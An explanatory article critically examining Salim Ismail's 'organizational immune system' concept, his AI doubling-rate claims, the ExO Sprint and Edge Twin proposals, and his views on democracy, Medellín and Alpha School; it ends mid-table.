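# Salim Ismail's "organizational immune system" and the pace of AI

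## The idea and its origins, 2007 to 2014

The "organizational immune system" is Salim Ismail's name for the rules, incentives and habits by which an established organization rejects disruptive ideas from within. Ismail, a Canadian entrepreneur and speaker, also argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and roughly a dozen other technologies improve by repeated doubling, while the companies, schools and governments that have to absorb them change in small, steady steps. According to Digital Journal's report on one of his 2026 talks, *How freaked out do you want to be*, he thinks most organizations will not survive the next decade in their current form.

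In *Singularity University Global Ambassador Salim Ismail on Exponential Organizations*, Socrates (2015) credits Ismail with founding or running seven early-stage companies. Google bought the last of them, Angstro, in 2010. Ismail was the founding executive director of Singularity University, a school at NASA's Ames center in California that trains leaders to manage fast-improving technologies. He now chairs OpenExO, which sells training built on his ideas. He traces the idea of an organizational immune system to an earlier job at Yahoo.

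### Brickhouse

In late 2006 Yahoo opened Brickhouse, a small incubator for turning employees' ideas into products, more than 40 miles from its headquarters. Caterina Fake, co-founder of the photo-sharing site Flickr, created it, and ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts for March 16, 2007* (2007) reported that Ismail would run it. Yahoo wanted to become more agile and to stop losing talented people, according to Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo Puts Addition on Brickhouse*.

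Ismail told the story in a 2016 talk and later posted the script, *How to Fix Civilization*. On his second day, a truck full of cubicles and couches pulled up at the empty office. Yahoo required every new office to have furniture within 48 hours. People as high up as Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, had given Ismail approval to operate independently, but the facilities man insisted on delivering because his bonus depended on it. He said Ismail could throw the furniture out afterward. Ismail spent an afternoon on phone calls up both chains of command before the man left. Three weeks later the truck came back because the man's new manager had noticed an office without official furniture. Human resources, legal and finance had their own rules too. By the end of his tenure, Ismail says, he was spending 80% of his time "fighting the mothership".

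Ismail recalled this nine years later, when he was selling a remedy for the problem. Accounts from the time are more positive. Jana's *Brickhouse* (2007) describes beanbag chairs and a foosball table, so the unit had evidently avoided cubicles. Employees were sending in up to 200 ideas a month, and a council of five executives, including Yang, looked at the best five to ten. Fire Eagle, a service for sharing one's location, took three months to build, about 65% less time than Yahoo's fastest ordinary development. In Elatable's *Valleywag fishes, Brickhouse thriving!* (2007), Bradley Horowitz, the executive above Ismail, insisted that the unit was "thriving". Neither account is neutral, since Ismail was Jana's main source and Horowitz was answering gossip about departures. Both also date from 2007, while the 80% figure describes the end of Ismail's tenure in 2008, so all of them may be right.

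Yahoo shut Brickhouse about two years after opening it, and not everyone blamed headquarters. Peter Merholz, who worked in user experience and knew many of the staff, argued in *Yahoo! Brickhouse Post* that innovation centers separate from the main organization "pretty much never work". He said their products have no route into the ordinary pipeline, and the people left doing maintenance resent those who get to invent. Ismail's recollection supports the point about resentment. He told HackerNoon (2022) that Yahoo kept publicizing his work and that other teams asked why he got to do it. Both men cite Apple to support their views. Merholz says Steve Jobs closed a separate research group there so that its people would work on the main products, while Ismail says Apple keeps small secret teams at the edge of the company, outside the normal reporting lines, and points them at other industries.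 Brickhouse's closure doesn't settle the disagreement, because it would have ended in much the same way whether headquarters had stifled it or never needed it.

### An older metaphor

Ismail first heard the phrase from Jeff Kowalski, then chief technology officer of the software company Autodesk, according to OpenExO's *(s)Mothered By the Immune System*, a chapter from the second edition of Ismail's book. It had appeared in print decades earlier, in Gifford Pinchot's *Intrapreneuring* (1985), a manual for would-be entrepreneurs inside large companies. One of the manual's ten commandments, which the textbook chapter *From Entrepreneurship to Intrapreneurship* reprints, is to build a quiet coalition, because "early publicity triggers the corporate immune system". By that rule, Yahoo mishandled Brickhouse, starting with the announcement that it had hired Ismail.

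In the 1990s the management scholar Julian Birkinshaw provided some evidence for the idea. *Subsidiary Initiatives to Develop New Markets*, an article he co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review in 1998, credits the concept to yet another person, Gerhard Schmidt of Hewlett-Packard. It opens with the Dundee, Scotland, factory of NCR, an American maker of business machines, which had shrunk from 6,500 employees to 770 by 1980. Jim Adamson, the new general manager, wanted Dundee to develop cash machines. This was officially the job of headquarters in Dayton, Ohio, and the developers there resisted. Adamson cooperated with them but privately kept funding his own research. By 1986 Dundee had 35% of worldwide shipments.

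*Fighting the corporate immune system* (Birkinshaw and Ridderstråle, 1999) offers broader evidence than a single turnaround. It compares 44 initiatives by managers of Canadian subsidiaries, deliberately including failures. When the opportunity lay in the outside market, the most successful managers found allies beyond the corporation early on and confronted the immune system only once the project was fairly well established. Birkinshaw and Ridderstråle use the term for the forces that resist such initiatives, and their definition doesn't depend on how fast technology is moving.

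The 2014 book *Exponential Organizations*, by Ismail, Malone and colleagues, supplied that link. It defines an exponential organization, or ExO, as one with at least ten times the output of its peers, thanks to new ways of organizing that draw on accelerating technologies. (Ismail was already discussing the term in an interview with Danaylov (2011), *We Are Already Gods, We Might As Well Start Acting As Such*.) The opposite, a linear organization, is hierarchical, averse to risk, and inclined to plan by extending the past. The book also offers a second test, a tenfold improvement in output over four to five years. That means doubling every 14 to 18 months, slightly faster than Moore's law as usually stated, the rule of thumb that computing power for a given price doubles every 18 months to two years. Ismail and colleagues are in effect asking companies to improve as fast as computers do,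 and they warn that people inside the company will try to stop it.

### How the rejection works

Ismail says managers build large companies for efficiency, predictability and precision, using standard procedures, performance indicators and five-year plans. These work well while the market is stable. Resistance begins when a new project draws away money or the best people, or points toward a market the company does not serve. Colleagues object that the strategy is unproven or that no competitor is pursuing it. Approvals stall, often without anyone identifiable blocking them. The legal and finance departments each apply a rule that makes sense on its own. OpenExO says opponents sometimes go on to end the careers of the people involved. The idea either dies outright or, in the other common outcome described in OpenExO's *Beyond Arithmetic*, loses everything disruptive through consensus-building.

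In the 2014 book, Gabriel Baldinucci, then strategy chief at Singularity University, gives two motives for this resistance. Employees defend the core business because it is the status quo, and they defend themselves because they gain more from that than from helping the organization. The facilities man acted almost entirely out of self-interest, since he had a bonus to protect and nothing against Brickhouse. Ismail calls the people, rules and procedures that block an idea "antibodies", which suggests a hostility that is missing from this story, his best example. In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI Comet Has Struck*, he traced the response to the amygdala, a part of the brain that he describes as scanning for danger. The cause affects the remedy, because familiarity or a good shock might overcome fear, but a bonus scheme keeps rewarding resistance until somebody rewrites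 it.

Immune systems also keep their hosts alive. In HackerNoon's summary of Ismail's view, the corporate kind attacks good and bad threats alike, so a rejection proves nothing about the merits of the idea. "Unproven strategy" is sometimes an accurate description. Ismail has come to concede part of this. His 2026 book, *The Organizational Singularity*, includes the caveat that the immune system "is not a catch-all excuse", because some AI projects fail when the models are not ready, the costs are too high, or somebody picked the wrong task. He still ranks internal resistance as the main cause of failure. To check that ranking, someone would have to judge independently which of the failed projects were worth pursuing.

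### Thirty steps and fifty folds

The second half of the argument is arithmetic, and Devex's *Exponential thinking* reports Ismail's favorite illustration. Thirty steps of one meter take a walker 30 meters. If each step is twice as long as the last (1 meter, then 2, then 4), thirty steps cover 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 meters, or about 1.07 billion. That is nearly 27 times around the Earth, though Devex and OpenExO both drop the fraction and give 26. The last step covers half of the distance. After twenty steps the walker has gone about 1,050 kilometers, under 3% of a single circuit, so an observer who judged by progress so far would badly underestimate the distance still to come.

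Folding paper illustrates the same point. A sheet 0.1 mm thick, folded 50 times, would be about 113 million kilometers thick, three quarters of the way to the Sun. *The Organizational Singularity* (Ismail, 2026), the slides for a May 2026 talk, starts with a 0.135 mm sheet, which would reach 152 million kilometers, far enough to get to the Sun. The arithmetic is right, but nobody could make that many folds, because each one halves the area, and an A4 sheet would end up as a column about seven nanometers wide. Real doublings also use something up, whether money, electricity or skilled people, and they slow down when it gets scarce.

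Some real cases do behave like the walker. The 2014 book's example is the Human Genome Project. According to *Why New Organizations are Ten Times Better, Faster and Cheaper than Yours*, the project sequenced 1% of the genome in its first seven years and the other 99% in the next seven. A straight-line forecast after the first seven years would have put the whole job at 700 years. With one doubling a year, going from 1% to 100% takes slightly less than seven years.

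Ismail is less careful with the rates he quotes in talks. He has said that the price-performance of solar cells has doubled steadily every 22 months for 40 years. That would be almost 22 doublings, or an improvement of about 3.7 million times, and a panel that cost $400 at the start would now sell for a hundredth of a cent.

### Slow or hostile

Ismail often treats hostility to new ideas and slowness as one complaint, but an institution can be slow without being hostile. In the Info-Tech Research Group interview, he goes from the antibodies that attack new ideas in big companies to democracies that cannot keep up because bringing a whole population along to a vote takes time.

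Ismail's own 2026 book cites an example from the economist Paul David's 1990 study of electrification. Factory owners readily adopted electric light, but they took about four more decades to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the factory floor to suit. Only that last change brought the productivity boom of 1919 to 1929. The difficulty of rebuilding a factory is enough to explain the delay, without any resistance within the organization.

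Hostility without slowness is just as easy to find. In the case of the furniture truck, headquarters met its 48-hour deadline. If Yahoo's bureaucracy had been slower, Brickhouse would have had a quieter first month. In the early 1980s, NCR's developers in Dayton were defending their territory against a product that was improving at an ordinary industrial pace.

So the arithmetic of doubling supports only the complaint about slowness. Where bonuses and turf block new ideas, they would do so even if technology stood still. An organization does lose more by rejecting new ideas when technology moves faster, and how much more depends on the technology's actual pace.

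### Does AI double every 8 to 10 weeks?

In the 2026 interview, Ismail said that AI doubles every eight to ten weeks, but he didn't say what doubles. A year holds 5.2 ten-week periods or 6.5 eight-week periods, so this rate would mean 37-fold to 90-fold growth a year. Moments later he said that all his technologies double every 6 to 30 months, a range that excludes his figure for AI.

Ismail was probably referring to performance for a given price, since he had opened his answer with Moore's law. If so, a task that cost $100 would cost between $1 and $3 a year later. His 2026 book gives figures to compare with that rate, though they measure the use of AI and not its quality. He puts the annualized revenue of the AI developer Anthropic at roughly $1 billion in December 2024 and $44 billion in May 2026. He also cites the research firm IDC, which counted about 28.6 million AI agents (systems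 that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction) in companies in 2025. IDC projects 2.2 billion agents by 2030, with the tasks they complete rising from 44 billion to 415 trillion.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI", according to Ismail | 37- to 90-fold | 8 to 10 weeks | 50,000- to 740,000-fold |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, December 2024 to May 2026 | 14-fold | 14 weeks | 3,000-fold |
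| Tasks completed by companies' AI agents, 2025 to 2030 (IDC projection) | 6.2-fold | 20 weeks | 240-fold |
| Number of companies' AI agents, 2025 to 2030 (IDC projection) | 2.4-fold | 42 weeks | 14-fold |

Even the fastest of these, the revenue of one company in the middle of a boom, took about 14 weeks to double. Within three years, the difference between doubling every 14 weeks and every ten compounds to a factor of more than 15. None of this refutes Ismail, because a technology can improve faster than people adopt it. But it does bear on his argument, because the AI that an established company encounters in its market is AI that somebody has put to use. Nobody can check his 8-to-10-week figure until he says what doubles.

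Even a correct doubling rate would describe an input, and an input's effects can grow at a very different rate. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a test score, and computing power doubles at regular intervals, the score rises in a straight line. If a project needs one week of programming and nine weeks of approvals, making the programming 90 times faster still leaves a project that takes just over nine weeks. Ismail reports a similar case from 2026, when Uber spent its whole annual budget for AI use in four months and its chief operating officer could not connect the spending to finished features. Ismail writes that individual productivity rose but the return to the firm did not.

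Ismail takes this as proof that the old organization is the bottleneck, and he may be right. But it also weakens his warning, because a company has to keep pace with its customers and competitors rather than with AI models, and most customers and competitors have approval chains of their own. Since the 2014 book, Ismail has answered by pointing to newcomers with no legacy systems to maintain. The danger to an established firm therefore depends on how many such newcomers can enter its industry, which can't be worked out from a doubling rate.

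## Companies: from ten-week sprints to AI-run units, 2015 to 2026

Ismail's first remedy was to keep disruptive projects out of the immune system's reach. In 2015 he told the consulting firm BCG that a large company should not try to turn itself into an exponential organization, because the attempt is slow, political and expensive. He said the existing business should stick to small improvements, and disruptive projects should go at "the edge", in a separate unit whose work the core business cannot stop. He wanted entirely new people there because he thought the old business lacked the right mindset.

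### Apple and the edge

Ismail's model is Apple's small, secret teams. In his 2016 talk, he listed the industries they had set out to disrupt: music first, then phones and tablets, and later payments, watches and healthcare. Because these industries lie outside the core business, the people who run that business have no reason to attack the teams.

The iPhone fits this badly. It took sales from the iPod, then one of Apple's biggest products, and newcomers did not build it. Scott Forstall, who led the phone's software, testified in a 2012 patent trial that Steve Jobs had barred him from hiring outsiders for the user interface but let him take anyone he wanted from inside the company. The team was therefore secret but hardly remote from the rest of Apple.

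In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), management scholars Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation and found a similar mix of distance and closeness. In 15 of them, the company set up a separate unit but tied it closely to senior management, and more than 90% of those reached their goals. All four teams that worked outside the established organization without that support failed, as did all nine cross-functional teams inside it. The pattern suggests that separation helps only when somebody at the top protects the unit and gets it the parent's resources. Even with Jerry Yang's approval, Brickhouse lost an afternoon to a furniture truck. With only 35 cases, four of them in the unsupported group, and no random assignment, the study can't prove much.

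### The ExO Sprint

In 2015 executives at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, asked Ismail how to put his book into practice. Together they devised the ExO Sprint, a ten-week program for producing disruptive projects while keeping the organization from rejecting them. It opens with what Ismail describes as a "shock and awe" workshop on the disruption about to hit the industry. More than 100 people attended P&G's workshop, according to OpenExO's *ExO Sprint Case Study P&G* (2023). Four teams of six then looked for projects, two for businesses that could disrupt the industry from the edge and two for ways to update the existing organization. At the end of a sprint, the teams pitch their projects to the company for funding.

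Ismail thinks the workshop is a key reason the method works, because it frightens incumbents enough that they don't attack new ideas as they normally might. The sprint's handbook, *Exponential Transformation* by Ismail, Palao and Lapierre (2019), warns readers that they may turn out to be part of the immune system themselves. Ismail compares the workshop to the drugs that stop a patient's body from rejecting a new kidney, but he doesn't mention that these drugs also weaken the patient's defenses against infection, so doctors check the organ before they transplant it. In a sprint, the equivalent check is the pitch, and Ismail reports that 95% of initiatives won full funding. At that rate, the panel, which heard only weeks earlier that standing still is not an option, rejects very few proposals.

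At P&G, all five initiatives won funding and were still going 18 months later. The claims have since grown. OpenExO's case study lists 25 initiatives, eight of them "on track" to deliver either $50 million or more in value or a tenfold rise in customer satisfaction. In *ExO Sprint for Global 5000 Companies* (2019), Ismail put the benefit at about $1 billion from a sprint that cost $400,000, a return of 2,500 to one. He doesn't itemize the $1 billion. Eight projects at $50 million each would total $400 million, so the rest would have to come from some projects worth much more or from other benefits. He also says the Mexican insurance broker INTERprotección doubled its revenue and tripled its profit after a sprint.

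A company's decision to fund a project doesn't show that the project succeeded. Neither Ismail nor OpenExO reports a control group, such as a similar division that skipped the sprint. The P&G executives had telephoned Ismail because they already wanted change, so their division may have been unusually receptive. Tony Saldanha, the P&G vice president involved, said that a sprint is "not about the qualitative or quantitative results" and that a company acts because it has to. OpenExO still sells the format. OpenExO's *Ideas are cheap. Organizational change isn't* describes a recent sprint at Siemens Energy in which 85 people worked on eight business problems.

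### Forty times the shareholder return

OpenExO's most ambitious evidence covers the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. In 2015 members of its community scored each company on 21 questions about the traits in Ismail's book, such as autonomy, experimentation and use of outside communities. OpenExO's *The Success Imperative* (2022) compared the ten highest scorers with the ten lowest through 2021. It reports four multiples, but the arithmetic behind the first two is inconsistent.

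| Measure | Top ten | Bottom ten | OpenExO's multiple | Multiple if the first two rows swap methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total market value, per year | 24.0% | 0.6% | 40 | 5 |
| Growth in total revenue, per year | 13.04% | 0.14% | 2.6 | 93 |
| Net profit as a share of sales | 18.7% | about 2.7% (implied) | 6.8 | – |
| Revenue as a share of assets | 88.2% | about 7.5% (implied) | 11.7 | – |

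OpenExO got the 40 by dividing one group's annual growth rate in market value by the other's. It got the 2.6 by comparing how far each group's revenue had risen by the end of the period. If it had used the second method for market value too, "40x higher shareholder returns" would have been about 5x. Dividing by a growth rate close to zero can produce almost any number. If the bottom ten had grown by 0.3% a year, the multiple would have been 80, and if OpenExO had used the median company in each group (13.6% and −2.4%), it would have been negative. Market value also leaves out dividends, so none of these figures measures shareholder returns.

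Fannie Mae, one of the bottom ten, probably accounts for much of the gap in asset turnover because it carries trillions of dollars of home loans on its books. HCA Healthcare, also in the bottom ten, brought in $1.18 of revenue per dollar of assets, more than the top ten's 88 cents.

The numbers vary across OpenExO's pages. *ExO Books* gives 3, 6.4 and 10.9 instead of 2.6, 6.8 and 11.7, with no explanation. *The Outstanding Performance of ExOs* says such companies do "about 4x" better, but that figure compares a separate list of ten companies with the S&P 500 stock index. In an interview in Pereira's *Breakthrough Data*, Ismail gives an earlier result from the Fortune 100. The top ten started at five times the market value of the bottom ten and ended at 16 times, so they grew about three times as much. Chander Nagpal, an OpenExO coach, then reran the analysis with a financial database and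 got 40.

The study does not show that Ismail's traits caused the fivefold difference. OpenExO acknowledges that it drew those traits from young technology companies, namely Google, Amazon and Apple, which then ranked at the top, while the bottom ten included oil refiners and pipeline companies. In effect, the study found that big technology companies outperformed oil companies between 2014 and 2021. Ismail's community scored companies whether or not they had used his model, yet OpenExO's *Fortune 100* credits the results to organizations "implementing" it.

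Two companies did not fit the pattern. General Electric scored in the top ten but then lost $35 billion over seven years. Costco scored 32 points to Walmart's 42.7, but its revenue then grew by about 8% a year, while Walmart's grew by 2.2%. OpenExO says General Electric stopped behaving like an exponential organization and Costco started to. That may be true, but if OpenExO can revise a company's status after seeing its results, no result can count against the model.

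Kristóf and Nagpal published the same four multiples in a peer-reviewed management journal in *How exponential organizations outcompete(d) their traditional counterparts* (2024), but Nagpal is the coach who had produced them, so the paper was not an outside check. Jüllig, a Copenhagen Business School student, gave a more independent assessment in *Exponential growth is a shortterm transient phenomenon* (2016). She concluded that no company can keep growing exponentially, though she thought parts of Ismail's design were useful for sharing knowledge. OpenExO has a financial interest in favorable findings. Its *ExO Leap* advertises one program at $120,000 for 90 days and another at $7,500 a month.

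### The Edge Twin

Ismail's 2026 book, *The Organizational Singularity*, makes a larger claim, that AI removes the reason big companies exist. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist if markets can coordinate work. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and enforce the contract. A company grows as long as it can organize one more task internally for less than it would cost to use the market. Ismail argues that AI agents will search, negotiate and monitor so cheaply that the case for the traditional firm "collapses". In his account, the company survives mainly as a legal shell, with a named person answerable for each serious decision.

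But Coase compared the cost of managing people with the cost of contracting, and AI can lower both. If it lowers the cost of managing faster, companies should grow, as Coase expected them to do with the telephone and the telegraph. Ismail's best number, which concerns work inside the firm, comes from Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University, who classified 65 common business workflows and found that 74% could, in principle, run correctly without any coordination. The share fell to 42% when Ju repeated the exercise on 13,417 occupational tasks, and he cautions that a correct result may not be a good one. Either figure would be a greater threat to middle managers than to large companies.

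The practical proposal is the Edge Twin, a unit of three to five people plus AI agents that reports directly to the chief executive. It rebuilds one existing workflow from scratch, preferably one that requires a lot of coordination and little judgment. Before starting, the company sets targets for speed, cost, errors and quality. The old and new versions then run side by side on the same inputs, for at least 30 days if the work is low-risk and 60 to 90 days otherwise. Staff record each time they overrule the agents, and the rate should fall over time. If the new version performs better, the company shuts down the old one completely and moves on to the next workflow.

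This is a much better test than the sprint's, because an Edge Twin has to beat a working alternative, not just persuade a panel. An Edge Twin is also expensive. Ismail estimates that a company with 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue would spend $2 million to $5 million in the first year. The new operation would become cheaper than the old one only after 18 to 30 months.

Whether a company needs a twin depends on its size. In companies with 50 employees or fewer, Ismail expects little resistance and would rebuild the whole company in place. Between 50 and 500, he says the chief executive should set up one twin. Above 500, he thinks the immune system will kill any change in the core or slow it until it is useless, so the twin must sit outside normal reporting lines. These are rules of thumb, and a simpler one is that a chief executive who can't name every employee and describe their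 work should build at the edge.

The plan also depends on the chief executive's judgment of the company. Before one of Ismail's 2026 sessions, 136 founders and executives rated their own firms' readiness out of 80. Ismail reports that chief executives gave an average of 49.4, while the officers in charge of AI or transformation gave around 35. The people choosing where to put the first twin may therefore be the most optimistic about their firms' readiness.

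Ismail offers a bet against software vendors such as SAP, which sell ready-made agents for the existing organization. By 2028, he says, people should compare companies that switched on such agents in the core with companies that ran separate Edge Twins. "One of us is wrong," he writes. The offer is welcome, but he doesn't say who will make the comparison or what they will measure. Companies that choose Edge Twins will also tend to have more committed leaders, which could help them whatever structure they use. A fair comparison would need a list of companies drawn up in advance, so that failed twins were still counted.

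### Marriott, used cars, Klarna and Block

Digital Journal reported that Ismail, in his 2026 talk, said Marriott had inside it every idea that became TripAdvisor, Airbnb and Booking.com, built none of them, and would be worth three times as much if it had. In 2012 Marriott and several rival hotel groups launched Room Key, a booking site that failed to catch on and has since closed, and in 2019 Marriott began renting out private homes. Those efforts came late, which supports Ismail. But ideas for travel sites were common in the late 1990s, and most of the companies that acted on one did not match Booking.com's success. Ismail's estimate assumes that Marriott would have won all three markets.

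Ismail's counterexample is a Chinese used-car company, which he did not name. It prices cars with a machine-learning model that analyzes photographs and engine noise, then buys at 10% below that price and sells at 10% above it. He said the company started in 2017 and had 80% of China's used-car market seven years later. China's dealers' association counted about 19.6 million used-vehicle sales in 2024, so an 80% share would be nearly 16 million vehicles a year. No known dealer comes close to that, and the market is famously fragmented. He may have meant a narrower segment.

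The book's main success story is Klarna, the Swedish payments company. Ismail writes that it froze hiring and used an AI agent to replace 700 full-time support workers, gaining $40 million a year on spending of $2 million. But Klarna announced in February 2024 only that the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents, which is a measure of workload, not dismissals. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the AI assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a human.

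Block, the American payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 jobs, roughly 40% of its staff, in early 2026 and abolished permanent middle management. Ismail says this validates the speed of his design, though he gives no measurement of it. He also calls Block a live experiment and criticizes it for lacking safety controls on its AI agents.

Klarna and Block are also awkward examples because both had thousands of employees and changed the core directly, which should have failed by Ismail's thresholds. His example of an Edge Twin is Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, which dates from 2018. He credits it with more than a billion customer interactions, which shows that people use it but not that it was cheaper or better than the bank's older service.

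### Resistance and returns

In his 2026 book, Ismail cites some direct evidence that employees resist AI. WRITER, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 knowledge workers, and 29% of workers admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI rollout. The figure doesn't show how many projects they stopped or whether those projects were worth continuing.

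The book also cites a 2026 survey by the Oliver Wyman Forum, part of a consulting firm, in which only 27% of executives said AI had met their expectations for return on investment.

In August 2026, OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in finding benefits from AI, published a 69-page report on companies' use of ChatGPT. According to Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026), the report showed no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, the measure by which Ismail expects investors to value companies. He could reply that these companies added AI to an old structure. That may be right, but the report could also have shown no correlation if the gains were delayed or small.

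### When rejection is the right answer

Ismail's case rests entirely on the inference that because organizations reject disruptive ideas, they should be stopped from doing so. The best argument against this is in his own book, where the figures he cites imply that most rejections are correct. Drawing on venture-capital research, he writes that only 20% to 30% of ventures reach a good exit. Investors had already picked those ventures from a much larger pool. For raw ideas, he cites a 1997 study by Stevens and Burley that put the rate of commercial success at 0.03%, or about one in 3,000.

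The cost of the mistakes is what matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that employees propose 100 projects costing $1 million each, of which 20 are good and 80 will lose everything. A hostile company funds five good projects and four bad ones, while a selective company funds 15 good and 20 bad.

| Policy | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Net gain if a good project returns $5 million | Net gain if it returns $20 million |
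|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 20 | 80 | $0 | $300 million |
| Hostile | 5 | 4 | $16 million | $91 million |
| Selective | 15 | 20 | $40 million | $265 million |

The hostile company kills three quarters of its good ideas, but when payoffs are modest it still does better than the company that funds everything. It does worse once a good project returns a little more than six times its cost. Ismail replies that payoffs are very uneven, with fewer than 5% of firms producing outsized returns that more than cover the failures. That is often true for startups. An Edge Twin, however, replaces a workflow the company already has, so it can't save more than that workflow costs. A $3 million twin would have to save $18 million to return six times its cost, and many invoice-processing workflows cost less than that.

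Ismail also tells companies to shut failing twins quickly, but warns them not to treat a twin's failure as evidence against the whole approach. Both make sense for a portfolio, but a company that follows this advice needs to decide beforehand how many failures would change its mind. The sprint, with its 95% approval rate, pushed companies toward funding everything. The side-by-side run at least lets a company find out cheaply which projects are bad, and so behave more like the selective company.

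## Democracy, cities and schools, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016, at a TEDx event in Toronto, Ismail extended his argument from companies to society. He said that every social institution has an immune system and that the problem is much worse in public institutions. He said people who try to update education have to battle the teachers' unions, and taxi drivers attack Uber, "quite literally in some cases". In government, he said, the existing policies are the immune system. Sonal Shah, a former White House official who then ran Georgetown University's Beeck Center, had told him that governments make most public policy "defensively and reactively".

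Ismail gave drones as an example. He said the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, reacts by banning them and then slowly eases the restrictions, so the full benefits would take 20 years to arrive. Two months before the talk, the FAA had already begun letting businesses fly small drones without individual exemptions. But pilots had to keep the drone in sight, which rules out most deliveries. The FAA did not propose a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight until August 2025, so Ismail's estimate of 20 years may turn out to be about right.

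He contrasted this with Uber, which he said had succeeded by deliberately breaking the law, winning public acceptance and waiting for policy to catch up. Two months later Uber tried this again with self-driving cars, carrying passengers in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A permit might not have saved her, but unlike someone who rides in an unlicensed taxi, she had not chosen to take the risk.

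### Too slow for democracy

In the Toronto talk, Ismail said people invented representative democracy when information was scarce and traveled at the speed of a horse. He said that information is now abundant, that people misinterpret and misuse it, and that "every major democracy today is broken". In his 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he instead stressed how slow voting is, and said "we're turning to autocracy so that we can get decisions made". He does not welcome this, because it leaves everyone at the mercy of one leader's whims.

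These complaints conflict. If people needed representatives because information was scarce, they could now vote directly on more questions, but that would take even longer. If the problem is too much consultation, representatives already reduce it. They can also act quickly when they agree. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law just over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

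Ismail's remedy is small democracies and, eventually, city-states. He says small countries handled the pandemic very well and big ones "failed miserably". But Bulgaria, with fewer than seven million people, had one of the world's highest death rates, while Japan, with about 125 million, had one of the lowest among rich countries.

Ismail's reading of elections is harder to check. He posted the script of his talk in January 2017, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, and added that the election "was an immune system response" by people who couldn't cope with the pace of change. By 2026 he was naming Trump among the leaders people turn to for faster decisions. Voters could want a leader who acts quickly to bring back the past, so the two readings can both be true. But if votes to slow things down and votes to speed them up both confirm the theory, no election can count against it.

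A testable version of Ismail's claim would predict where the reaction should be strongest. Frey, Berger and Chen did something like this in *Political Machinery* (2018), and found that Trump did better in areas where exposure to industrial robots had grown more. That supports Ismail's link between technology and the vote, but it also suggests a simpler motive than fear of the new, which is job loss, since robots had taken some of the jobs in those areas.

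### The Medellín project

Ismail adapted his ten-week sprint to public policy and took it to the mayor of Medellín, Colombia. They picked four problems (transportation, corruption, healthcare and education) and raised money from local foundations. Ismail set up a nonprofit, the Fastrack Institute, to run the process and eventually give the method away. Its head was Rodrigo Arboleda, who had run One Laptop per Child, a project to supply schoolchildren with cheap computers.

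The teams take each problem through four layers. In the technology layer, they ask what drones or autonomous cars, for example, could do for transportation. The design layer covers how the solution would look in society, including the stories people tell about it. The third layer is funding, through taxes, charges per use or privatization. Ismail considers the last layer, the social one, the most important. It covers regulation, safety and law, so that the city settles the rules before anyone develops the technology. This is close to the opposite of Uber's method, which he had just described.

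His example was the road to the airport in the next valley. The drive over the mountain took about 45 minutes, and one truck skidding in the rain could close the road for the day. Ismail proposed flying packages across by drone, which he said would cut traffic by up to 40% at a tenth of the cost of a conventional solution.

Medellín got a conventional road tunnel, about eight kilometers long, which opened in August 2019 and cut the drive to around 20 minutes. The regional government had signed the contract in the late 1990s, so Ismail was right about the delay. There is no sign that the drone cargo service ever operated.

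The city later tested drones, with no known link to Fastrack. H13N, a local news outlet, reported approval for flights along one kilometer of the Medellín River. The flights would start with deliveries and were partly meant to gather information for regulators. A second stage would extend the route to 25 kilometers. Payload is a bigger obstacle to Ismail's plan than regulation. In 2021 Daniel Salamanca, a drone operator, told Finance Colombia that his company's aircraft carried at most five to eight kilograms. Replacing one ten-tonne truckload would take 1,250 flights at eight kilograms each.

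### Universities and Alpha School

In the 2026 interview, Ismail predicted a "massive collapse" in education. He calls higher education "job schooling", because students earn a credential in accounting or engineering and then try to sell it to employers. He says that in future they will start from a problem they want to solve and learn the skills it requires. His model is Elon Musk, who went into cars, rockets and energy without experience in any of them. But Musk had degrees in physics and economics, and he hired many conventionally trained engineers.

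US undergraduate enrollment rose slightly in fall 2026, but undergraduate enrollment in computing programs fell by more than 12%, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released that October. Over two years, computing lost 18% of its undergraduates and 27% of its graduate students. Press coverage linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. If that is the reason, students are still treating college as job training, as Ismail says, but they are switching subjects instead of leaving.

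He expects AI to deliver school lessons while teachers become mentors and coaches. He cites Alpha School, a network of private schools where, he says, children finish a day's academics in 90 minutes to two hours and spend the rest of the day on workshops. Alpha charges up to $75,000 a year and promises that students will learn twice as much as their peers. Its adult "guides" motivate students but don't plan lessons or grade homework, according to Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*.

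Alpha's internal data, first reported by The New York Times, are less impressive. Only 42% of students met the goal of learning twice as fast in both math and reading. Among those who started in the bottom half nationally in math, 37% had met the math goal by winter. A student can miss the goal and still learn faster than average. But scores over a few months are noisy, so some children at any school would meet it, and nobody has published a comparable figure for similar children elsewhere. Guides and parents also told Wired that students worked late into the night to reach their goals, which casts doubt on the two-hour claim.

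Alpha's high fees make it hard to separate the school's effect on scores from the effect of which students attend. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the test behind Alpha's published scores, told Scientific American that the scores may reflect "who's attending the school". Publicly funded schools provide better evidence. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compared what Alpha's leaders told state officials with the results of state exams.

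| School | What Alpha's leaders told officials | State exam results |
|---|---|---|
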